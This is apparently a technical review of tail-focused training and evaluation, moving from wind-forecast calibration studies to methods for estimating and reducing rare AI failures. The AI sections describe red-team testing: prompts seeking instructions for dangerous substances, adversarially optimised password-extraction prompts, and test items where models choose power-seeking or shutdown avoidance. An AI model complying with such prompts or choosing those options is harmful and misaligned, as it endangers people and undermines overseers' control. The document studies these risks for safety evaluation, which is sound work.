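Wessel and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. The first was again the threshold-weighted CRPS. The second was a direct penalty on tail miscalibration. It combines the occurrence ratio $O$ with $q(u)$, the $u$ quantile of the values $z_i$ from the severity check. For a tail-calibrated forecast $O=1$ and $q(u)=u$, so the penalty is

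$$\text{TMCB}=\int_0^1\big|\,O\,q(u)-u\,\big|\,du,$$

and training minimises the CRPS plus $\gamma$ times this number.

Suppose the forecasts describe the severity of extreme winds correctly, but such winds occur twice as often as forecast. Then $O=2$, $q(u)=u$ and the penalty is $\int_0^1u\,du=0.5$. If extreme winds occur half as often as forecast, the penalty is 0.25, so forecasting half the true frequency is penalised twice as heavily as forecasting double the true frequency.

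Opposite errors can also cancel. If extreme winds are twice as frequent as forecast but always fall in the milder half of the forecast tail, then $q(u)=u/2$ and the penalty is zero. Wessel and colleagues accept this, but say the combination is less common in practice than a tail that is too light or too heavy in both frequency and severity.

A simpler penalty would depend only on severity and leave out $O$. In tests, this version brought the values $z_i$ closer to an even spread but made every other measure much worse, because it did not reward forecasting the right number of extreme winds. This problem resembles the forecaster's dilemma.

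The penalty is also awkward to compute, because calibration can only be measured over many forecasts and a small batch may contain hardly any extreme winds. Wessel and colleagues therefore first trained the networks in batches on the CRPS, which scores each case separately, then fine-tuned them with the penalty added, using the whole training set at every step. For the generative models, they also had to replace a ranking of samples, which has no usable gradient, with a smooth approximation.

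### Results for the three types of model

The table shows the percentage improvement on the test data, with $\gamma=5$, over the same type of model trained on the CRPS alone. For the networks, Wessel and colleagues averaged each measure over the 100 runs before calculating the improvement.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
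| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | 0.12% | −13.6% | 44.8% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187.2% | 65.4% |
| Regression networks | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | 0.28% | 10.2% | 48.9% |
| Regression networks | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | −15.8% | 2.3% |
| Generative models | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | 0.43% | 1.2% | 49.3% |
| Generative models | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42.4% | 56.9% |

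Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three types of model and worsened the CRPS by only 0.09% to 0.15%. The ordinary linear model had an average CRPS of 1.01 metres per second, so its CRPS rose by about a millimetre per second. Overall calibration also improved slightly in the networks.

Despite these large improvements in tail calibration, the tail score improved by only 0.12% to 0.43%. The tail score also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish days with extreme winds from other days, and the new loss added no information about that. Better calibration helps people who use the stated risk directly, for example to decide whether a 2% chance of a dangerous wind justifies stopping work, much more than people who only need to know which days are riskiest.

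The direct penalty involved a larger trade-off. It gave the linear and generative models the best tail calibration, but it worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS in all three types. A model can reduce the penalty by making its forecasts less informative. For example, the climatological forecaster issues the same forecast every day and is tail calibrated. The linear model's CRPS became 4.77% worse, the largest CRPS loss in the table. Its overall calibration worsened by 187%, a figure that is so large because the ordinary model was very well calibrated to begin with. In absolute terms, tail calibration improved by more than overall calibration worsened.

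In the regression networks, the penalty improved average tail calibration by only 2.3%. This average hides the large differences between runs seen in the earlier comparison of 100 networks. The penalty helped the runs with the worst tail calibration and could slightly harm those whose tail calibration was already good. Both additions to the loss made the runs much more alike. For someone who trains only one network, the average improvement may understate the value of avoiding a bad run.

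Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty on overall miscalibration. It worsened tail calibration by 10% in the linear models and 59% in the regression networks, but improved it by 33% in the generative models. They think the penalty widened the generative forecasts, so fewer observed winds fell outside the range of the 250 samples.

In the linear models, raising $\gamma$ improved tail calibration up to a point, after which the gains levelled off. Overall calibration got worse still. At large values of $\gamma$, fitting with the calibration penalties could also become unstable.

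### How much of the difference comes from flexibility

In the second UK study, the linear model lost 0.09% and the neural models lost 0.11% and 0.15% under the same loss function, compared with a 3.64% loss in the first study. Since the linear model also lost very little, these results don't show that neural networks reduced the trade-off. The two studies differed mainly in their loss functions and thresholds. The 3.64% loss came from training on the tail score alone, whereas the smaller losses came from training on a mixed loss function with a moderate $\gamma$.

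The higher threshold probably helped too. A wind of 12.5 metres per second is more than twice the 90th percentile for the inland group. At many inland stations, most forecasts give such a wind almost no probability, so the extra weight hardly changes the loss there.

The training procedure makes the comparison between linear and neural models even less clear. Wessel and colleagues fitted each linear model fully to the mixed loss, but fine-tuned the regression networks for just 50 steps from their CRPS-trained state. The networks' performance in ordinary cases may have dropped only slightly partly because they had little time to move away from that state. Training them fully on the mixed loss would show whether it drops further.

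Flexibility may help, since the gains rise from 0.12% for the linear model to 0.28% for regression networks and 0.43% for generative models, while the losses rise by less. All of these differences are small and come from the same 15 months of test data.

The swapped weights in the Dutch study allow a fairer test because they compare the models under the same weight. With the nearly flat weight, the linear model gained at most about 2% in Brier skill over its ordinary version, while the networks gained about 5% at high wind speeds with no visible loss at lower ones. With the sharp weight, the linear model became more accurate for extreme winds and less accurate for ordinary ones, while the networks became less accurate at almost all wind speeds. The networks seem to have benefited more than the linear model from a mild emphasis on the tail, but to have handled a strong emphasis worse. Some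 of the 5% gain may be due to averaging ten networks and changing the distribution.

### Beyond wind speed

All three studies concern wind speed in north-western Europe, and two of them use the same stations and dates. The trade-off may differ for rain, because most days have little or none and the heaviest falls are far larger than the total on a typical wet day. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* notes that threshold-weighted scores can serve as a training loss, but its own results only compare finished forecasts. For temperature, *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a generative AI weather model, uses the threshold-weighted CRPS to evaluate forecasts of hot and cold extremes, with a separate threshold for each location.

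Comparing such models is also difficult because a score tends to favour models trained on it or on something similar. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) makes this point about squared error, which many researchers use both to train AI weather models and to rank them. It describes an alternative that recalibrates each model's forecasts against the observations, then scores them with a threshold-weighted CRPS. This removes much of the advantage a model gets from its training loss, so the score reflects how well its forecasts could predict extremes after recalibration.

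Such a test on the UK models would help to show whether tail training improves more than calibration. If the tail-trained models still scored better after recalibration, they would have learned something extra about when extreme winds occur. If the advantage disappeared, a modeller could have trained on the ordinary CRPS and corrected the tail afterwards. The test would also hide the main benefit that Wessel and colleagues found, because recalibration removes the miscalibration that their new losses reduced.

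## Forecasting AI failures too rare to appear in tests

Extreme winds were uncommon in the UK and Dutch data, but every study had some to learn from, whereas a developer who tests an AI system for severe failures may have no examples. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would contain no such prompt 99% of the time, yet ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million independent prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as three in a million, or 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

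Testers can use importance sampling, which means making failures more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. They can also measure how close the system comes to failing on each input and extrapolate.

### Importance sampling

Let $g(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The tester draws inputs from another distribution $h$, under which failures are more common, and gives each failure a weight of $g(x)/h(x)$. The average is then the true failure rate, because

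$$\sum_x h(x)\,\frac{g(x)}{h(x)}\,C(x)=\sum_x g(x)\,C(x),$$

as long as $h$ gives some probability to every input that causes a failure. Oversampling inflated the forecasts of the medical models, but here the weight corrects for it exactly.

Suppose one prompt in a million is dangerous, and the system fails on 20% of those prompts and on no others. A tester draws 1,000 prompts, half of them dangerous, and sees about 100 failures. Dangerous prompts are 500,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the estimated failure rate is $100/(1{,}000\times500{,}000)$, or one in five million, which is correct. An ordinary test would need about five million prompts to find one failure.

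But the tester had to know which prompts were dangerous. If another kind of prompt also causes failures and the test rarely includes it, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three small language models of one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate how likely a model was to rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely continuation of a random input. For each model and each of eight types of input, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost never have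 found a target.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that tend to make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, spending more time on those that make the target more likely, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

Their main extrapolation method uses the model's activations (its internal numbers) just before the final step. It splits each run's activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial ones, enough to estimate probabilities far below $1/n$. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest token score.

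Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $p$, the loss is

$$\frac{q}{p}-\log\frac{q}{p}-1.$$

This score is proper, and its expected penalty for a wrong forecast depends only on the ratio of the forecast probability to the true one. The penalty is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Across the operators with different cut-offs, the loss gives cut-off $c$ a weight of $1/c^2$, which rises even faster as $c$ approaches zero than the weight implied by boosting's loss.

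Both importance-sampling methods beat the main extrapolation method, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving every target the same estimate. Among the importance-sampling methods, the random walk did better on larger models and the position-by-position method on smaller ones. Many estimates were zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. The scores therefore somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be for a developer who does not know any true probabilities and so cannot make that adjustment.

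Importance sampling also depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that looks random but is determined by the input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

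### Newer sampling methods

Several papers from 2026 propose more efficient ways to find these failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model's varying responses to one query are harmful. The method shifts the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from this altered model, and reweights the responses. For sycophantic and made-up answers, it had much lower error than plain sampling, with a larger advantage for rarer answers.

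*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead alters the model's parameters, using gradients to find a change that makes the event more likely. If the altered model strays too far from the original, a few responses can get enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. Checking the method required repeated estimates for hundreds of events, which limited the size of the models studied.

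*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of changing it, and moves the computing budget towards unfinished responses that seem likely to lead to the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches among the activations of trained models, and warns that finding one failure is different from estimating how often failures occur. Schwarzer and Niekum also list Dorman and colleagues' *Rare event analysis of large language models* (2026) among the applications of importance sampling. The paper on weighted ensemble sampling describes the field as being at an early stage.

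### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying, and that chance differs from prompt to prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast how likely a model is to comply with the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment.

They start with the probability $p$ that a response to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific response, the model's own token probabilities give $p$ directly. Otherwise the tester has to sample many responses and count. They then convert $p$ into a risk score,

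$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37.

Next, they sort the $M$ test prompts by risk score and keep the $k$ highest, with $k=10$. About $i/(M+1)$ of all prompts should score at least as high as the $i$th highest test prompt, so each of the ten scores comes with an estimate of its rarity. If $F$ is the distribution of scores across prompts, the method assumes that the highest scores lie near a straight line,

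$$\log\big(1-F(\psi)\big)\approx a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares. To forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set the share on the left to $1/n$, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\!\big(-e^{-\psi_n}\big).$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives a failure probability of one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million, although no test prompt came close to those values.

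The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that risk scores are of the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

The forecast scores also give other measures of risk. One is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful response exceeds a chosen level. Another is the chance of at least one harmful response among $n$ prompts, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This chance can be large even if no single prompt is very risky. For example, 10,000 prompts that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful response have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

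### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers computed the probability of a particular harmful answer. In a second experiment, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant) and multiple-choice questions with options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

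For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the risk scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for $-\log p$. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
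| Share of prompts above a chosen probability, dangerous substances | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error for the riskiest prompt was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The errors varied widely. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests helped, and when 900 prompts were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

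The direction of the errors matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the riskiest prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test, because checking the forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much. Forecasting from a million test prompts to ten billion uses is a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, at least ten times larger than any they studied. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

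### How many scores to use

The forecast is designed to depend on the highest risk scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the line is fitted to the top 10. The other 990 affect it only through their number, so they could all be much lower without changing the forecast. The fitted normal distribution uses every score, so its mean and spread depend mostly on ordinary prompts, and an error in its assumed shape carries over into the tail.

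This emphasis on the tail doesn't worsen forecasts for ordinary prompts, because nobody uses the line to make them. When Jones and colleagues need the whole distribution to calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer, they use the observed scores for common prompts and the line only for rarer ones. Describing the two groups separately avoids the conflict that a single parameter created in the earlier example of moderate and severe harm.

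Choosing $k$ still means trading off noise against bias. With $k=10$, a few unusual prompts can tilt the line, and extrapolation magnifies the tilt. A larger $k$ reduces the noise but includes more common prompts, for which the relationship may curve. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the error to fall and then rise again as $k$ grows, unless the tail is nearly straight.

They calculated the error from noise for an exactly straight tail and a deployment about eight times as large as the test. The expected squared error, relative to the squared spread of the scores involved, was 0.74 with ten scores, 0.16 with 50 and 0.018 with 1,000. More scores improve the forecast this much only if the tail stays straight over the wider range.

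Even on a straight tail, the forecasts tend to be too high when $k$ is small. The usual estimate of rarity treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they are, which makes the line climb too fast. With $k=10$ and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the expected score of the riskiest prompt in a deployment 4.6 times as large as that. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail, but the random variation remains.

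### Why the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error for the riskiest deployment input into three terms, apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}\approx \underbrace{T}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{C}_{\text{curvature}}-\underbrace{G}_{\text{missing kind}}.$$

The noise term $T$ comes from chance variation in the highest scores. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from a multiplying factor, which is the rate at which scores rise as inputs become rarer. The curvature term $C$ depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster.

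The term $G$ appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. In the earlier example, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts was 1.7%. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is of a kind that has a 50% chance of producing a harmful response. A test of 1,000 prompts contains none of these 95% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 almost always contains at least one. The forecast is then about 30 times too low, even if the test scores fall on a straight line.

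Forecasts for real prompts were also too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Since noise usually pushes the forecast up, this shortfall suggests that the cause is the shape of the tail or missing kinds of prompt.

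A better forecasting formula might correct for curvature, but no formula that uses only common inputs can predict scores on a rare kind of input if the two sets of scores are only weakly related. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model.

### Training a model to be predictable

At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set and compare its forecasts with the highest deployment scores. If $\psi_{(j)}$ is the $j$th highest deployment score and $\hat\psi_j$ is its forecast, the loss is

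$$\sum_{j} w_j\,\big(\hat\psi_j-\psi_{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where the sum covers only scores rarer than any in the test set. The weights $w_j$ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Both the forecasts and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce the error by changing either.

This loss is a forecast error, not a proper scoring rule. It lacks a proper score's guarantee of favouring the true distribution, because training changes the outcomes as well as the forecasts and so leaves no fixed distribution to match. When Wessel and colleagues trained their wind models, only the forecasts changed. Here the loss can fall because the outcomes become easier to predict, whether or not the system becomes safer. For example, a model that is about equally likely to fail on every input would be very predictable and possibly very dangerous.

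Schwarzer and Niekum saw this problem when they trained a language model to keep a password secret. When they used no safeguard and kept the same split at every step, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Their safeguard is a mask on the gradients that lets training push a risk score only downward. If the forecast is 1.7% and the worst deployment prompt has a probability of 50%, training may lower the 50% but may not raise the test scores to increase the forecast. Some scores can still rise, because all prompts share the same parameters and lowering one score can raise another.

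The random splits also matter because, with a fixed split, training can adjust the scores of the particular inputs in the test set without improving forecasts for new ones. When Schwarzer and Niekum used the mask with a fixed split, the model became safer but its forecast error increased.

They also add a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour. For language models, the penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. For the agent described below, training directly rewards good performance on a separate set of tasks.

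### The password game and the gridworld

In the password game, the instructions contain a secret word that the model must never reveal, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Each forecast used 44 test prompts to predict the worst of 891 deployment prompts. Three of these 935 prompts were adversarial, meaning that a search algorithm had optimised them against the original model. A random split leaves all three out of the test set about 87% of the time, so the untrained forecast is usually too low.

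In the gridworld, an agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. The risk score is the agent's regret, which is how far its expected return falls below the best possible return. The task was to use results from 96 layouts to forecast the highest regret among 1,920.

Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with training that only reduces risk (or, in the gridworld, raises return) and with a correction that adjusts the forecasts without changing the model. They measured errors on passwords and layouts that the models had not trained on.

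| Result | Trained for predictability | Trained for low risk or high return | Forecast correction only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Password game: squared error divided by | about 60 | below 6 | below 6 |
| The same, with corrected forecasts | about 75 | below 6 | – |
| Gridworld: squared error divided by | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| The same, with corrected forecasts | 52 | 26 | – |
| Gridworld: rise in mean return | 27% | 18% | – |
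| Gridworld: worst regret divided by | 3.5 | 2.6 | – |

In the password game, training for predictability improved the forecast much more than the alternatives did, and it lowered the highest leak probability about as much as direct risk reduction did. In the gridworld, ordinary training for return improved the forecast as much as training for predictability did, until the correction was added to both.

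The results held under several further checks. The loss depends only on the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. In a test of 8,064 longer replies, the original four-billion-parameter model revealed it 388 times, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model never did. Forecasting methods not used in training also became more accurate, which suggests that the model had not merely adapted to one formula.

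The first run on an eight-billion-parameter model reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. The training was too short, and the original forecast error was already small because the model revealed the password almost every time on many prompts. With stricter instructions and new adversarial prompts, the error fell by a factor of at least 131 at all four model sizes, from 0.6 billion to eight billion parameters.

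Training also helped when the test and deployment prompts came from different distributions. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt, the original squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, but training with the same mismatch reduced it by a factor of 59. This training required samples of the deployment prompts. A general similarity check cannot replace such samples, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a tiny overall difference between two distributions can hide an arbitrarily large difference in their tails.

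### What happened to ordinary behaviour

In the password results, training for predictability changed the model's behaviour on everyday prompts less than direct risk reduction did. At the first token of a reply without reasoning, where the risk scores apply, the KL divergence was about half as large. At the first generated token it was over 100 times smaller, but that token almost always just opens the model's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that ordinary behaviour barely changed.

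Sample replies give a more useful comparison. Of 16 everyday prompts, the original model answered 15 normally, models trained for predictability answered 14 to 16, and models whose risk was reduced directly answered at most nine. Sixteen prompts are enough to reveal broken replies but too few to detect a modest decline in quality.

In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the replies collapsed, both with training for predictability and with direct risk reduction. Schwarzer and Niekum had applied the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour at the token that opens the reasoning, which left the reply unprotected.

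They then developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. Instead of using the mask, this version lets a score that has fallen below its original value rise back towards that value, and penalises any rise above it. A second penalty discourages compression, in which training squeezes the highest scores closer together. Compression shrinks all three error terms, so it makes forecasts more accurate even if the tail is no straighter.

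The next table compares this version with the mask. The password game here uses the stricter instructions and a different way of averaging, so the numbers are not comparable with those above. The "without compression" column shows the trained scores rescaled to remove most of the effect of compression. The last two columns are in orders of magnitude.

| Prompts and method | Squared error divided by | Without compression | Fall in highest risk | Fall in median risk |
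|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passwords, mask | 185 | 0.20 | 44.5 | 29.7 |
| Passwords, minimal change | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Toxic prompts, mask | 6.4 | 0.18 | 46 | 39 |
| Toxic prompts, minimal change | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With the mask, the rescaled error was about five times as large as the original, so the improvement came from compression, not a straighter tail. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic because other ways of removing compression would give other values. Compression still helps someone who wants an accurate forecast and a safer model, but it requires a large change to the model.

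The minimal-change version improved the forecasts much less, by factors of 4.4 and 3.2, and most of that gain did not depend on compression. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts, and nearly all its replies to everyday prompts were normal. However, each of the 40 sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, and the largest increase was about tenfold.

Improving the forecast therefore trades off against leaving the model alone, but this differs from the body-tail trade-off in the wind studies. Schwarzer and Niekum never score forecasts of common outcomes, so they cannot show whether those forecasts got better or worse. They measure changes in the system's behaviour, which may be harmless or even welcome. In the minimal-change password runs, for example, the median risk fell further than the highest risk, so the body of the distribution moved more than the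 tail.

The gridworld agent's 27% higher return shows that rare severe outcomes can be made more predictable without worsening ordinary performance, since nearly all layouts are ordinary. But the training loss also rewarded return directly, and the 27% gain was measured on the same tasks that supplied this reward. Training for return alone also raised return, by 18%. The experiment therefore does not show that the forecast loss by itself preserves or improves ordinary performance.

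Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to eight billion parameters and leave tests on frontier models to later work. Their method also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. They expect it to be most useful when a developer must make many forecasts from small tests, because the large sets then need to be scored only once.

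## Training AI systems on their worst cases

A developer can train a system directly on the cases where it does worst, rather than making its failures easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this can lower a model's highest risk scores but does not aim to make them predictable. The main loss functions for this are conditional value at risk, exponential tilting and worst-group loss.

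### Three losses that emphasise bad cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If $L$ is the loss on a random case, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is a loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases from the rest. Only cases with losses above $\eta$ affect the model's parameters. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary average loss.

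Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on each of the first eight of ten cases, 6 on the ninth and 16 on the tenth. Its average loss is 3. With $\alpha=0.2$, its CVaR is the average of the two worst losses, which is 11. The formula gives the same answer at $\eta=6$. Only the tenth loss is above 6, and it is above by 10, so the result is $6+5\times\frac{10}{10}=11$. Model B has a loss of 3 on each of the first eight cases, 5 on the ninth and 7 on the tenth. Its average loss is higher, at 3.6, but its CVaR is only 6.

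Exponential tilting keeps every case but gives bad ones more weight. The loss is

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big],$$

with $t>0$, and each case's influence on training is proportional to $e^{tL}$. A very small $t$ gives the ordinary average, and a very large one gives the single worst loss. With $t=0.2$, the tenth case has 65% of the total weight in model A.

Worst-group training requires groups that the developer has defined beforehand. It minimises

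$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[L\mid \text{group } g],$$

the highest average loss in any group. Suppose the ninth case and one of the first eight are in Welsh, and the others are in English. Model A has an average loss of 2.9 in English and 3.5 in Welsh, so training concentrates on Welsh, even though the loss of 16 is on an English case.

| Loss | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.6 | A |
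| CVaR, worst 20% | 11.0 | 6.0 | B |
| Tilted, $t=0.2$ | 6.6 | 3.8 | B |
| Worst of the two groups | 3.5 | 4.0 | A |

Each of these losses is the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the cases, subject to a limit or penalty. CVaR lets the weight of any case rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its normal value. Tilting allows any reweighting but subtracts a penalty equal to $1/t$ times the KL divergence from the original weights. Worst-group training can move weight only between whole groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prefer groups because a wider choice of reweightings can train a model for implausible worst cases.

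Labelling errors can also dominate these losses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has much noisier labels than the others, the model either overfits that noise or cannot reach equal losses across groups. CVaR is more vulnerable to labelling errors because a wrong label usually produces a high loss. If one label in a hundred is wrong and the model is otherwise accurate, the worst 1% of cases are mostly labelling errors.

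### What happens to the probabilities

A tail-weighted score can stay proper because it weights thresholds. CVaR and tilting instead weight cases by the model's loss on them, which can make a false forecast score best even if the loss on each case is a proper score.

Suppose every use of a system has a 10% chance of failure, and a developer minimises the CVaR of the Brier score with $\alpha=0.2$, which is the average score over the worst fifth of cases. For any forecast below 50%, failures have the highest losses, so the worst fifth contains all the failures and an equal number of ordinary uses. The best forecast is therefore 50%. In general, if the true chance $q$ is below one half and is the same for every use, the best forecast is $q/\alpha$ or 50%, whichever is lower.

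Tilting the log score distorts the odds by a simple formula. The best forecast $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(1+t)}.$$

With $t=1$, a true chance of 10% becomes a forecast of 25%, and 0.1% becomes 3.1%. As with class weights, the distortion preserves the ranking of cases and is reversible in theory. Raising the forecast odds to the power $1+t$ would recover the true odds.

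The effect of worst-group training depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups depend only on the input, such as the language of a request, the true probabilities minimise the expected loss in every group, and so also the highest group loss. But training may leave errors in the easier groups as long as their losses stay below the worst group's. If the groups depend on the outcome, worst-group training acts like class weighting. For example, if failures form one group and ordinary uses another, and the inputs don't help predict which will occur, the forecast that minimises the worst-group loss is 50%, however rare failures are.

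These distortions matter when a system outputs a probability. In most fine-tuning of language models, the loss is based on the text that the model writes, so there is no forecast to distort. The concern there is whether ordinary replies get worse.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on three classification tasks:

- **Birds.** The model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.
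- **Faces.** The model decides whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- **Sentences.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and in the smallest group they appear in sentences that do follow.

An ordinary model can do well on average by relying on the background, the person's sex or the word "never", but it fails on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained image and language networks to minimise either the average loss or the worst-group loss. They tried both losses with standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data perfectly. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

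| Task and setting | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, worst-group training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Birds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Faces, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
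| Faces, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Faces, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentences, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Sentences, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With early stopping on the face dataset, worst-group training raised the worst group's accuracy by 63 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. The drop in the average understates the loss for everyone else because the average includes the worst group's gain. If blond men are the worst group for the ordinary model and are as rare in the test data as in the training data, accuracy for everyone else fell by about 3.4 points.

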